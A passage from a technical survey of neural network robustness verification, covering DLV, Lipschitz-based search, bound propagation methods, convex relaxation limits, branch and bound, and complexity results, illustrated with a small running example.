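The first experiment used a small network that classified points as above or below a curve. It had three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each and was more than 99% accurate. The region was a square extending 1 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11), and the step was also 1, so DLV tested the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. All nine points had the same class, so the decision was safe with respect to these manipulations, even though the curve ran through the square.

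DLV then moved to the first hidden layer and selected two of its 20 values. The refined steps there corresponded to a denser set of points in the square. The network put one of these points in the other class, so refinement corrected the false result from the input layer. The example also shows that, even with two inputs, a result of "safe with respect to the manipulations" can be wrong about the region.

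The image networks were far larger, and DLV started its search in a hidden layer for most of them.

The network for handwritten digits (MNIST) had 600,810 weights, and its first hidden layer had 21,632 values. DLV selected at most 150 of these values and moved each by 1. For most images, it found a class change after altering fewer than 100 values, and for some after fewer than 30. When the researchers allowed only 40 values to change, DLV reached the output layer on some images and reported every layer as safe. Finding an adversarial example took up to several minutes.

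The network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had 1.25 million weights. In one example, the researchers raised the number of selected values in steps from 25 to 145. The decision changed only at 145, when the network classified the image as a truck. With 500 selected values, DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find an adversarial example. The changes were visible in some of the altered images.

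**German traffic signs.** The multi-path search took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign, which the network had recognised with a confidence of 1.0, so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79. It took seconds to alter a speed limit of 80 so that the network classified it as 30, with a confidence of 0.99.

For VGG16, a network that classifies large photographs, DLV selected 20,000 of the second layer's 3,211,264 values to search. It tested two photographs of street signs. For one, altering 6,346 values, about 0.2% of the layer, made the network classify the sign as a bird house. For the other, DLV found no class change and reported the image as safe.

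Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also compared DLV with two attack methods on 500 MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method changes all pixels at once by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the network's error. The saliency map method changes the pixels that most affect the output, one after another. DLV used the single-path search in the first hidden layer.

| Method | Setting | Images misclassified (%) | Average L2 | Average L1 |
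|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | pixel change 0.1 | 17.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Fast gradient sign | pixel change 0.2 | 70.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Fast gradient sign | pixel change 0.4 | 97.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 hidden values | 52.3 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 hidden values | 79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 hidden values | 98 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Saliency map | pixel change 0.1 | 92 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
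| Saliency map | pixel change 0.4 | 99 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances appear to be averages over the pixels, because the L1 values are below the L2 values. Under the earlier definitions, which add up the changes, an L1 distance cannot be smaller than the corresponding L2 distance.

As an attack, DLV was weaker than the saliency map method, which needed changes only about half as large in L2. With 150 hidden values, DLV found no counterexample for 21% of the images, while the saliency map method at its stronger setting failed on 1%. So a simple attack succeeded on at least a fifth of the images where DLV had failed. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the attack could make changes outside DLV's regions.

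DLV did better on a single image of a 7 when it explored many paths in the input layer. It found a version that the network classified as a 3, at an average L2 distance of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for the saliency map method.

### What "safe" means for VGG16

Minimality is the hardest condition to meet. The input layer of an image network has a natural smallest step, one grey level in one pixel. But as the earlier count for MNIST showed, even one-level changes produce far too many images to test. Hidden activations are real numbers with no such smallest step. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, and DLV used a step of 1 in the starting layer of every experiment listed in their appendix.

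Refinement was approximate as well. When the deeper steps had to reproduce the shallower ones exactly, they became so small that the search took too long. DLV therefore accepts a chain of steps that passes within a chosen precision of the right activation. The researchers set this precision to 1.0 for all the image networks, the same as the starting step. Theorem 3 assumes exact refinement, so it doesn't cover these runs. The class could change at the activation that the chain was supposed to reach but only passed near.

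For the second street sign, "safe" therefore means that DLV changed up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in one layer by 1, in groups of five and in a fixed order, and found no change of class. It did not select the other 99.4% of the layer's values. This was a systematic test of one photograph, and it gives no certified radius in pixels because the search began in a hidden layer and nobody specified a region around the image itself.

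*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which includes a new implementation of DLV, describes similar limits on the guarantee. It calls the original DLV complete, but sound only if the solver's search tree is minimal. The new version builds its tree using a rule of thumb, which may not produce a minimal one. To avoid false proofs, it can report a property as violated without having found a counterexample, so it is sound but not complete.

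The counterexamples don't depend on any of these conditions, so DLV was more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

### Successors that search only the input

Several of the same researchers soon replaced minimality with a condition based on the Lipschitz constant. If a network's confidence can change only slowly as its input changes, testing a sufficiently fine grid of points can rule out a class change between them. The new methods also searched only the input, no longer the hidden layers.

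*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presents a method for finding image changes that make a network misclassify, using only the network's outputs and not its weights. The method uses a standard image-processing technique to find distinctive spots in a picture, and treats the search as a game in which one player picks a spot and the other changes pixels near it. On 1,000 dashboard-camera images, it made the winning network of a traffic-light recognition contest misclassify by changing an average of 4.85 out of 37,632 input values, and took 0.3 seconds per image. In some cases, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green.

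In theory, the method can also prove safety. Wicker and colleagues show that a grid is fine enough if its spacing is at most 2ℓ/K, where K is the Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs of different classes. But if inputs can take any real value, ℓ is zero, because two inputs just on either side of a class boundary have almost the same confidence. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from a dataset, but this gives too high a value. The game also has roughly 10⁶⁰ states for small images, far too many to search completely.

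Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, removed the problem with ℓ by using the margin at each grid point instead. If the margin is large enough, the Lipschitz constant rules out a class change anywhere in the surrounding cell. In the running example, each score changes by at most twice the L-infinity distance, so the method bounds the change in the margin by four times that distance. The lowest margin within 0.6 of (1, 0) is 0.05, so a grid spacing of 0.025 is enough, since no point is more than 0.0125 from a grid point. This takes 49 points along each side of the square, or 2,401 in all. With n inputs, the same spacing would take 49^n points.

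The DeepGame tool computes upper and lower bounds on the maximal safe radius. Each adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound, and each completed part of the search gives a lower bound. For one MNIST digit, after a few rounds, the nearest adversarial example found was at an L2 distance of 2.84, more than 200 times the proved safe radius of 0.012. Both bounds improve as the search continues, but a single round for the lower bound could take hours. DeepGame also assumes that the user already has a valid Lipschitz constant.

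A third successor searches for the lowest value of the output directly. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the fact that if a function has the values w(a) and w(b) at two points and Lipschitz constant K, it can't fall below

(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2

anywhere between them. In the running example, keep x1 at 1 and let x2 vary from −0.6 to 0.6. The margin is 0.05 at one end and 2.45 at the other, and K is 2. The formula gives 1.25 − 1.2 = 0.05, so two runs of the network prove that no such change to x2 alters the decision. When the bound is too low to prove the property, their tool, DeepGO, runs the network at the point where the bound is lowest and repeats the calculation on both sides of it. For several inputs, it nests one such search inside another.

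The time this method takes depends mainly on how many inputs may change, and much less on the size of the network. On a two-input network with 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds, while another verifier had needed almost eight minutes on a more powerful computer. For image networks of up to 19 layers, Ruan and colleagues let only eight pixels vary at a time, but each could take any value from black to white. One network classified a digit as 0 with 99.95% confidence. DeepGO showed that no setting of the eight pixels could lower this below 74.36%, so changing them could not change the decision.

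Unlike DLV's result for VGG16, this is a guarantee about the image, but it covers only eight of 196 pixels. It also requires a valid K. DeepGO can estimate K from the slopes measured so far and add a safety factor. Ruan and colleagues show that the estimate becomes large enough in the limit, but it may still be too small when the search stops, so a bound based on it would not be a proof.

These searches remained in use. In 2023, Kwiatkowska and Zhang listed the game-based method as one of several incomplete approaches and noted that it had been extended to video. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) builds on the same line of research and presents another tool for computing the range of a network's outputs with guarantees.

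None of DLV's three successors kept its search through hidden layers. But the covering condition is also central to bound propagation, a family of methods that calculate, for each layer, a region containing every reachable activation, without testing individual points.

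## How are guaranteed bounds carried from the input to the output?

Bound propagation starts from the perturbation region and computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every activation the region can produce. If the margin is positive everywhere in the last set, the decision is the same for every input in the region. Albarghouthi describes this as running the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one. Each set meets the covering condition from the previous section by construction, so the method is sound.

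The exact set of reachable activations is usually too complicated to store, so verifiers enclose it in a simpler shape. The shape also contains points that no allowed input produces. These extra points can make a proof fail even though the decision holds, in which case the verifier returns "unknown", but they cannot make it certify a decision that doesn't hold.

Most current verifiers work this way and differ mainly in the shape they use. In the 2025 competition described by Kaulen and colleagues, the top two tools used linear upper and lower bounds, the next two used zonotopes, and the fifth and sixth used star sets. The ranking also reflects the hardware the tools ran on and how they split hard problems into cases.

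### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each value. Suppose a neuron computes the weighted sum w1·v1 + … + wn·vn + b, and each vi lies within a radius ri of a midpoint ci. The sum then lies within

|w1|·r1 + … + |wn|·rn

of the midpoint w1·c1 + … + wn·cn + b. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

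The boxes of hidden values in the previous section were interval bounds. When the input of the running example changes by up to 0.6 from (1, 0), both ReLU inputs lie in [−0.2, 2.2]. The lowest margin in the resulting box is −0.95, so the interval bounds cannot prove that the decision stays the same, even though the true minimum margin is 0.05.

For a change ε of at most 0.5, the hidden values range from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε, so the bound is m ≥ 1.25 − 4ε. It is positive for ε below 0.3125, half the exact radius of 0.625. The entire gap comes from treating h1 and h2 as independent, because a box cannot represent their dependence on the same inputs.

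### The envelope of an undecided ReLU

Better shapes track this dependence by writing each value as a linear formula in earlier values. Weighted sums are easy to handle because a weighted sum of linear formulas is also linear. A ReLU whose input range lies on one side of zero is easy too, since it either returns its input unchanged or outputs zero.

An undecided ReLU, with l < 0 < u, has a bend at zero that no single line can follow. A verifier instead encloses it between two lines:

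α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α in the allowed range.

At z = 0 the upper line lies −u·l/(u − l) above the true value. This gap is 0.183 for the range [−0.2, 2.2] and 0.6 for [−1.2, 1.2], which has the same width. For a given width, the upper line therefore loses little precision when a neuron's range barely crosses zero and the most when the range is centred on zero.

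### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope, introduced earlier for comparing two runs of a network, writes every value as a midpoint plus fixed multiples of shared terms, each between −1 and 1. At a change of 0.6, the inputs of the running example are x1 = 1 + 0.6a and x2 = 0.6b. For an undecided ReLU, the usual method gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one and adds a new term for the distance between them. After rounding, this gives

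h1 = 1.008 + 0.55a + 0.55b + 0.092c

h2 = 1.008 + 0.55a − 0.55b + 0.092d.

When we subtract h2 from h1, the shared term 0.55a cancels, which could not happen with intervals. This leaves m = 1.25 + 1.1b + 0.092(c − d), whose minimum is about −0.033, so the proof still fails, but by much less.

How the zonotope encloses the ReLU matters as much as the choice of shape. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network on which one zonotope fails to prove the decision but a pair of zonotopes succeeds. In their method, the verifier cuts the zonotope where the ReLU input is zero, applies the ReLU to both parts and encloses the results in one new zonotope. If the verifier instead encloses the ReLU between the two parallel lines, a single zonotope is enough to prove that the margin is at least 0.1, which is also its true minimum.

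A star set has the same kind of formula as a zonotope, but the shared terms must also satisfy linear inequalities. These allow the verifier to split a star set at zero when a ReLU is undecided and continue with both parts, without adding any approximation. In the running example at 0.6, this produces three star sets and the exact minimum of 0.05. However, the number of sets can double at every undecided neuron.

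The alternative that takes less computation keeps one star set and adds the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, with the upper line as an upper bound on h. Finding the lowest margin then requires linear programming, which minimises a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. In the running example, the lowest margin is again −0.033.

NNV, one of the star-set tools in the 2025 competition, supports both exact and approximate analysis. When a property is false, the exact analysis can construct the complete set of counterexamples, while most tools report only a single failing input.

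### Linear bounds substituted backwards

The most widely used method begins at the output. It appeared under two names, CROWN in 2018 and DeepPoly in 2019, which Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe as mathematically identical. To find a lower bound on the margin, it does the following:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations.
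2. Replace each activation that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. Replace each ReLU input with its weighted sum of the activations one layer earlier, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then find the lowest value of the resulting formula over the perturbation region.

In the running example, h1 has a positive weight and h2 a negative one. A common rule sets α = 1 when u is larger than −l, as it is here. The bound is then

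m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.917·(x1 − x2) − 0.183 + 1.25

= 0.083·x1 + 1.917·x2 + 1.067.

At (1, 0) this formula equals 1.15. Moving each input by up to 0.6 can lower it by at most 0.6 × (0.083 + 1.917) = 1.2, so the margin is at least −0.05.

For ε above 0.5, the same steps give m ≥ 1.75 − 3ε, which is positive when ε is below about 0.583. When ε is at most 0.5, neither ReLU is undecided, so the bound is exact. The method therefore certifies about 93% of the true radius, while intervals certify half of it.

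The remaining loss comes entirely from the two ReLU envelopes. The formula is lowest at (0.4, −0.6), where it gives −0.05 and the true margin is 0.25. At that point x1 + x2 is −0.2, so the lower line gives h1 as −0.2 instead of 0. The upper line gives h2 as 1.1 instead of 1.0. These errors of 0.2 and 0.1 add up to the full gap of 0.3.

Before this calculation can start, every ReLU needs a range [l, u]. The verifier gets good ranges by running the same backward procedure from each hidden layer. A deep network therefore requires many passes, but each takes only about as long as a backward pass in ordinary training, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

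The procedure uses only additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, ran it under encryption-like protocols that let the network's owner and the input's owner compute a certificate together without revealing the weights or the input to each other. The results matched those of the ordinary calculation, and each took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection.

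### Why the loss grows with depth and width

Interval bounds ignore the dependence between neurons, and the resulting error compounds from layer to layer. Suppose every layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, plus constants large enough to keep all ReLUs active. Two such layers turn (x1, x2) into (2·x1, 2·x2) plus constants, so an input range of radius r should become an output range of radius 2r. Intervals give a radius of 2r after the first layer and 4r after the second, which is twice the correct width, and after ten layers they are 32 times too wide.

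Wider layers make this worse. With 64 neurons per layer, some arrangements of weights of 1 and −1 add a factor of 64 every two layers. Linear bounds remain exact in both cases because no ReLU is undecided.

Linear bounds lose precision at undecided neurons. Each one can add an error of up to the size of its weight in the formula times the largest distance between the ReLU and the line that replaces it. A wide layer has many such neurons. If one layer's ranges are too wide, more neurons in the next layer are undecided and their envelopes are taller, which widens the ranges in later layers. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe this cascade as a risk even for methods that try to improve the bounds.

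A larger perturbation is harder to certify because it lowers the true minimum of the margin and also makes more neurons undecided, so the bound falls faster than the minimum. In the running example, each extra 0.01 of ε above 0.5 lowers the true minimum by 0.02 and the linear bound by 0.03.

### Regions that are not boxes

The last step of the backward method works for other distances too. Under L-infinity, a linear formula can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients within radius ε. The L2 bound uses the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients instead of that sum, and the L1 bound uses the largest absolute value.

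*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extended the step to attacks that may change any t pixels by any amount. The worst case for a linear formula is found by calculating how far each pixel alone could lower the value, then adding up the t largest reductions. A box would be useless here because it would have to allow every pixel to change at once. The new calculation made an existing verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest problems.

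Although the last step is simple for L2 regions, they are still harder to handle because the ReLU envelopes use a separate range for each neuron. Together these ranges form a box. When a box encloses an n-dimensional ball, its corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far in 784 dimensions. The lines must be valid even in those corners, which no allowed input reaches.

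Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, reduce this loss by also tracking the stretched and rotated ball that a layer's weights produce. A 2025 version enclosed this ball in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which worked well only for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. On five image classifiers not trained this way, the new method raised verified accuracy, the share of test images both classified correctly and certified, by 17% to 57.5% over the best previous methods. Improved bounds usually bring far smaller gains for L2 changes.

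### Attention and other layers

The backward method can handle ReLU and any other operation that can be enclosed between linear bounds, such as the S-shaped function tanh or max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists transformers among the networks that the verifier α,β-CROWN supports. The zonotope tool PyRAT also handles transformers and softmax.

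Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain attention layers. These compute weighted averages of activations, using weights that themselves depend on the activations. A verifier therefore has to bound products of two varying numbers as well as the exponentials and division in softmax. If x is at least lx and y is at least ly, then (x − lx)·(y − ly) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound:

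x·y ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

Similar inequalities give upper bounds. If both factors range from −r to r, the lower bound at x = y = 0 is −r², although the true product is 0. Doubling the ranges quadruples this error, but it only doubles the gap of a ReLU with range [−r, r], which is r/2. A tool that supports attention gives valid bounds, but they may be too loose to prove anything about a large region.

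### Choosing the slopes

The lower line's slope α is free, and the choice can greatly affect the bound. In the running example at 0.6, only the slope for h1 matters. The bound is −0.95 for α = 0, no better than with intervals, and −0.05 for α = 1. The best slope, 11/12, gives −0.033 and raises the certified radius from 0.583 to 0.588.

A method called α-CROWN improves the slopes by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the lower bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early gives a weaker but still valid one. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats DeepPoly as the special case with no such steps, and notes that each step requires another full backward pass.

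LeCates and Wu compared their new implementation, Luna, with auto_LiRPA, the standard implementation that the top two tools of the 2025 competition rely on. The slopes that most tighten the final bound can widen the ranges of hidden neurons, so Luna never replaces a range with a wider one. It also searches separately for the best lower and upper bounds.

With 20 steps each on an ordinary processor, Luna's bounds were narrower on average for five of eleven sets of competition problems, equal for four and very slightly wider for two. The largest improvement was about 10%, a modest gain from carefully reimplementing the same algorithm. On graphics processors, Luna was usually two to three times faster.

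### The convex relaxation barrier

Neither the best slopes nor the star set with all three inequalities can prove the running example at 0.6. All of these methods enclose each ReLU using only its own input z. The tightest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph is the triangle formed by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. (A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) No method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron.

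Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applied to a large family of existing verifiers, and measured how restrictive it was. They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the full linear programs for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from a much faster method. The nearest adversarial examples that a standard attack found were at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius.

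An attack can miss closer adversarial examples, so the true radii may be smaller than these figures suggest. But where Salman and colleagues had exact answers, the linear programs also left most of the gap to those answers open. Faster or more careful versions of the same idea would therefore not have helped much.

### Using more information about each neuron

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, passed the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. Instead of bounding h2 in terms of the single number x1 − x2, their method bounds it in terms of x1 and x2 separately, using the range of each. In the running example at 0.6, one of the resulting inequalities is

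h2 ≤ x1 − 0.833·x2 + 0.1.

We can check it at the four corners of the square, which is enough because ReLU is convex. Together with h1 ≥ x1 + x2, it gives

m ≥ 1.833·x2 + 1.15 ≥ 0.05,

which is the exact minimum. The same method certifies every ε below 0.625, so on this network it loses nothing at all.

| Method | Lower bound on m at a change of 0.6 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.95 | 0.3125 |
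| Linear bounds with α = 1 | −0.05 | 0.583 |
| Zonotope, best α, or triangle | −0.033 | 0.588 |
| Each ReLU bounded using x1 and x2 | 0.05 | 0.625 |
| Exact | 0.05 | 0.625 |

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a way to pick the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast version certified more images than any method limited by the barrier could.

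The other way past the barrier is to enclose several neurons together. In the running example, the single inequality h1 − h2 ≥ −1.2, which contains both hidden values, would prove the decision at 0.6. Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes them only for a few neurons, selected with rules that verifiers already use to decide which neurons to split on. Added to the verifier Marabou, the method solved 49% more local robustness problems on fully connected MNIST networks and cut running time by 17%.

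### Can a relaxation ever be exact?

Different networks can often compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. Baader and colleagues asked which functions have at least one ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every box of inputs. Among piecewise linear functions of one variable, intervals are enough for those that only rise or only fall, and linear bounds also handle convex functions such as |x|. Joint relaxations of several neurons handle every piecewise linear function of one variable.

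With two inputs, methods that enclose each ReLU using only its own input fail to give exact bounds even for max(x1, x2). The obvious network for this function computes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to reach 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5, which gives the network an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network for this function has the same problem.

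Using both inputs removes it, because the ReLU is at most 1 − x2 and so the sum is at most 1. Baader and colleagues count bounds of this kind as multi-neuron relaxations, while Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call theirs single-neuron, so the claim that no single-neuron relaxation can be exact depends on how "single-neuron" is defined.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that relaxing whole layers jointly does not always give exact bounds either. In their example, the first hidden layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| from the layer's outputs u1 and u2. This is at least 1 for every output the layer can produce, but it is 0 at (1, 1),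 so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Larger output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together does not avoid this problem. If the relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, one can add layers that pass their values on unchanged until it no longer spans the part of the network that causes the error. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier, and they have checked all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

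The theorem shows that hard networks exist for every such method, but these may not include the networks people train. The running example shows that a modest relaxation can be exact. Mao and colleagues also proved that every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which layer-by-layer joint relaxation is exact, but their construction has no practical use because it needs the exact output bounds in advance.

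A verifier that relies on convex relaxations must therefore split hard problems into cases to be complete. Better relaxations still help, because they can settle a case while some of its neurons remain undecided. In the worst case, splitting with the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than splitting with the triangle, and on one family of networks it needs exponentially fewer than splitting with DeepPoly.

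## What happens when the bounds are inconclusive, and how large a network can be verified?

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This technique, called branch and bound, can turn an incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier. With it, the best tools can now prove properties of a network with 138 million weights, but they still fail on many problems about transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights.

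### Splitting a problem into cases

In the running example with changes of up to 0.6, the linear bound on the margin was −0.05, although the true minimum is 0.05. Both ReLUs are undecided. Suppose the verifier splits the problem on h2:

- If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is zero. The margin is then h1 + 1.25, which is at least 1.25.
- If x1 − x2 is zero or positive, h2 equals x1 − x2. Since h1 is at least x1 + x2, the margin is at least (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 1.25 = 2·x2 + 1.25. This is at least 0.05, because x2 is at least −0.6.

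The two cases cover every allowed input, so the decision is proved. The verifier did not need to settle h1 because a loose bound on it was enough. The same split works for every radius below 0.625, the exact value.

Splitting on h1 would have worked less well. When x1 + x2 is positive, the verifier would still have to use the upper line for h2, and the bound at (0.6, −0.6) would be −0.033, so that case would need a second split.

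A verifier can also split the input region. If it splits the square along x2 = 0, then x1 − x2 is at least 0.4 in the lower half, so h2 is no longer undecided there and the bound is again 0.05. In the upper half the bound is about 1.12. Splitting inputs is effective when a network has few of them, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would produce 2^784 pieces. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger networks.

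In the general procedure, the verifier keeps a list of open cases. It takes one, computes a lower bound on the margin, and closes the case if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits the case in two and adds both parts to the list. It stops with a proof when the list is empty, or with a counterexample as soon as it finds one. Splitting on neurons must eventually end, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the margin is a linear function of the input, and a linear program can find its exact minimum over the inputs in that case.

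With n undecided neurons there can be 2^n such final cases, but most proofs close cases long before every neuron is fixed. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list tree sizes of 163 to 2,535 cases for the verifier α,β-CROWN on five sets of image classification problems. They also found that a split almost always improves the bound, with exceptions in at most 3.4% of the steps from a case to one of its parts. These exceptions can occur because the verifier searches for new slopes each time. Their method therefore splits several neurons at once and skips computing the bounds in between, which cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

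A verifier can also split a problem by which pixels the attack changes, rather than by input boxes or neuron states. An attack that may change any five pixels of an MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits these sets into groups and bounds a whole group at a time. On fully connected networks, its tool settled 87.2% of the five-pixel problems, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier tool.

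### Solvers and exact searches

Some verifiers instead hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. One approach is mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For an undecided ReLU with input z, output h and input range [l, u], it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

These conditions force h to equal z when a is 1 and to equal zero when a is 0. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, they describe exactly the triangle from the previous section. A solver typically starts from this relaxation and then fixes a at 0 or 1 where necessary, which amounts to splitting the neuron.

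The 2017 solver Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It first solves the problem without the ReLUs, then repairs neurons whose output isn't the ReLU of their input. It splits a neuron only when the repairs keep failing. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) counts both approaches as forms of branch and bound. Current tools mix them. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, and FOCUSBRANCH uses it for pixel sets that can't be split further.

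Lim and colleagues' method, LayerCert, computes the exact robustness radius by exploring outwards from the reference input. Each combination of on and off neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, within which the network is linear. An earlier method, GeoCert, visits these regions in order of distance and stops when the next region is further away than the nearest class boundary found so far.

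In the running example, the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 divide the plane into four regions. The reference input (1, 0) lies in the region where both neurons are on, and the nearest class boundary there is 0.625 away. Two neighbouring regions begin at a distance of 0.5, so the search must check them, but neither contains a closer boundary. The fourth region begins at a distance of 1, so the search can stop and return 0.625.

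LayerCert orders this search by layer. The first layer's neurons cut the input space into large regions, the second layer's neurons cut each of those into smaller ones, and so on. LayerCert explores the large regions first and divides one only when it is the next nearest. This has two advantages:

- **Less computation.** To find the distance to a large region, LayerCert needs only the inequalities for the layers that define it. Lim and colleagues proved that, apart from certain ties in distance, each optimisation problem LayerCert solves corresponds to a different one that GeoCert solves with at least the same constraints. LayerCert therefore never solves more problems, or larger ones.
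- **Earlier pruning.** If interval bounds show that a large region contains no class boundary within the radius of interest, LayerCert can discard it together with all the smaller regions inside.

Both methods return the exact radius, unlike DLV, which also worked through a network layer by layer. But the test networks were small, with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each, and only distinguished the digits 1 and 7. On every network, the fastest method was a version of LayerCert that used bounds to prune or to choose a better starting point. However, on a network with three layers of 50 neurons, every method exceeded the 30-minute limit on at least one image.

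### How hard is the problem in the worst case?

Complexity theory is the study of how the time needed to answer a question grows with the question's size. A yes-or-no question is in P if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the question's size. It is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The hardest questions in co-NP are called co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every question in NP, the class in which "yes" answers have such evidence. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

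Deciding whether a ReLU network is robust under L-infinity perturbations is in co-NP because every failure has short evidence. Wurm uses a list of which neurons are on and which are off as this evidence, since a counterexample itself might contain very long numbers. Given the list, a linear program can check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. Branch and bound does the same calculation once it has fixed every neuron as on or off.

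Wurm shows that the problem is also among the hardest in co-NP by translating logical formulas into networks. For a formula with n clauses, the network's output can reach n if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and otherwise never exceeds n − 1. An algorithm that could always bound the output quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

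Wurm's results for ReLU networks depend on the definition and the distance:

| Local definition | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | at least as hard |
| Standard robustness | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | at least as hard |
| Lipschitz robustness | co-NP-complete | in co-NP, completeness open | not settled |

The argument for membership in co-NP fails for L2 because the distance condition is not linear. The global form of standard robustness is co-NP-complete under L-infinity. Asking whether a counterexample exists is the reverse of asking whether the decision is robust, so it is NP-complete wherever the table lists co-NP-complete. All three local definitions can be checked in polynomial time under L-infinity and L1 if the network has no ReLUs or other non-linear functions.

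Lim and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating the exact radius to within a factor of about ln n is NP-hard, where n grows with the size of the problem.

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every complete verifier must be slow on some networks. The hardness results do not show that trained networks are among them. They also do not apply to bound propagation without splitting, which runs in polynomial time because it is allowed to answer "unknown". Small examples can still be easy even when the problem is hard in the worst case. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Three of those tools also attempted a set of problems about small transformers trained to recognise photographs, and none solved more than 62% of these problems.

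### What verifiers could solve in 2026

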